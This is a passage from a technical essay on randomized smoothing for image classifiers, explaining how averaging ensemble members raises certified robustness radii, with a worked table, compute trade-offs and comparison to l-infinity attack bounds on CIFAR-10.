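An attacker who moves the picture also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies around it. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the label's probability can't fall below one half. The proof doesn't depend on gradients, so it holds for a vote, a hard router or CrossMax as well as for a smooth network, and gradient masking can't inflate the result.

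Horváth and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, explain why an ensemble is a good choice for f. Under noise, a member's margin, the amount by which the correct class leads the next one, varies from copy to copy. Averaging the members' scores reduces this variation. If the margin of each of k members has variance v, and the margins of any two members have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

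v · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Suppose a single member's margin follows a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. It gives the right label on 84% of noisy copies, so with σ = 0.25 the certified radius is 0.25. Averaging doesn't change the mean margin, but the narrower spread raises p and enlarges the radius:

| Members | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
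| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

This use of averaging is safer than relying on members to fail independently under attack. The attacker doesn't choose the noise, so a correlation measured on random noise is the right one to use, and the proof already accounts for the attacker's perturbation. The gain still depends on how differently the members respond to noise, and networks trained the same way on the same data probably respond similarly. If the mean margin is negative, averaging makes the ensemble more consistently wrong.

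Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* that ordinary ensembles gained only a little certified robustness over a single model. They proved that, for smooth models, a certifiably robust ensemble needs diverse gradients and large confidence margins, and they proposed training the members for both.

The main drawback is the amount of computation each prediction takes. The defender can't compute p exactly, so it has to be estimated from noisy copies. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 99.3%, which certifies a radius of 0.62 when σ is 0.25. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is 0.95, but ten members would then need a million network evaluations for one picture, whereas Ensemble everything everywhere needs one.

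If the defender needs only a fixed radius, far fewer copies may be enough. For a radius of 0.25, 40 copies suffice if they all agree. Horváth and colleagues use this kind of saving to reserve the long computation for difficult pictures.

With the same compute, the defender could run one network on ten times as many noisy copies instead of running ten networks. That makes the estimate of p more precise but doesn't raise p. In the example, a single member can never certify more than 0.25, however many copies it classifies, while ten members with a correlation of 0.5 can approach 0.34. A single larger network might also raise p, so the comparison should include one.

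These radii are small next to the usual l-infinity bound. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 produces an l2 change of 1.74, about five times the radius of the ten-member ensemble. A radius of 0.34 guarantees protection only against l-infinity perturbations of up to about 1.5/255. A larger σ can certify larger radii, but the extra noise makes the pictures harder to recognise.

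A defender could smooth the complete system of router and specialists, and the guarantee would hold, but the router would probably become much less useful. With σ = 0.25, the noise moves a typical pixel value by about 64 steps out of 255, eight times as much as the usual attack does, and would hide most of the traces that identify a perturbation type.
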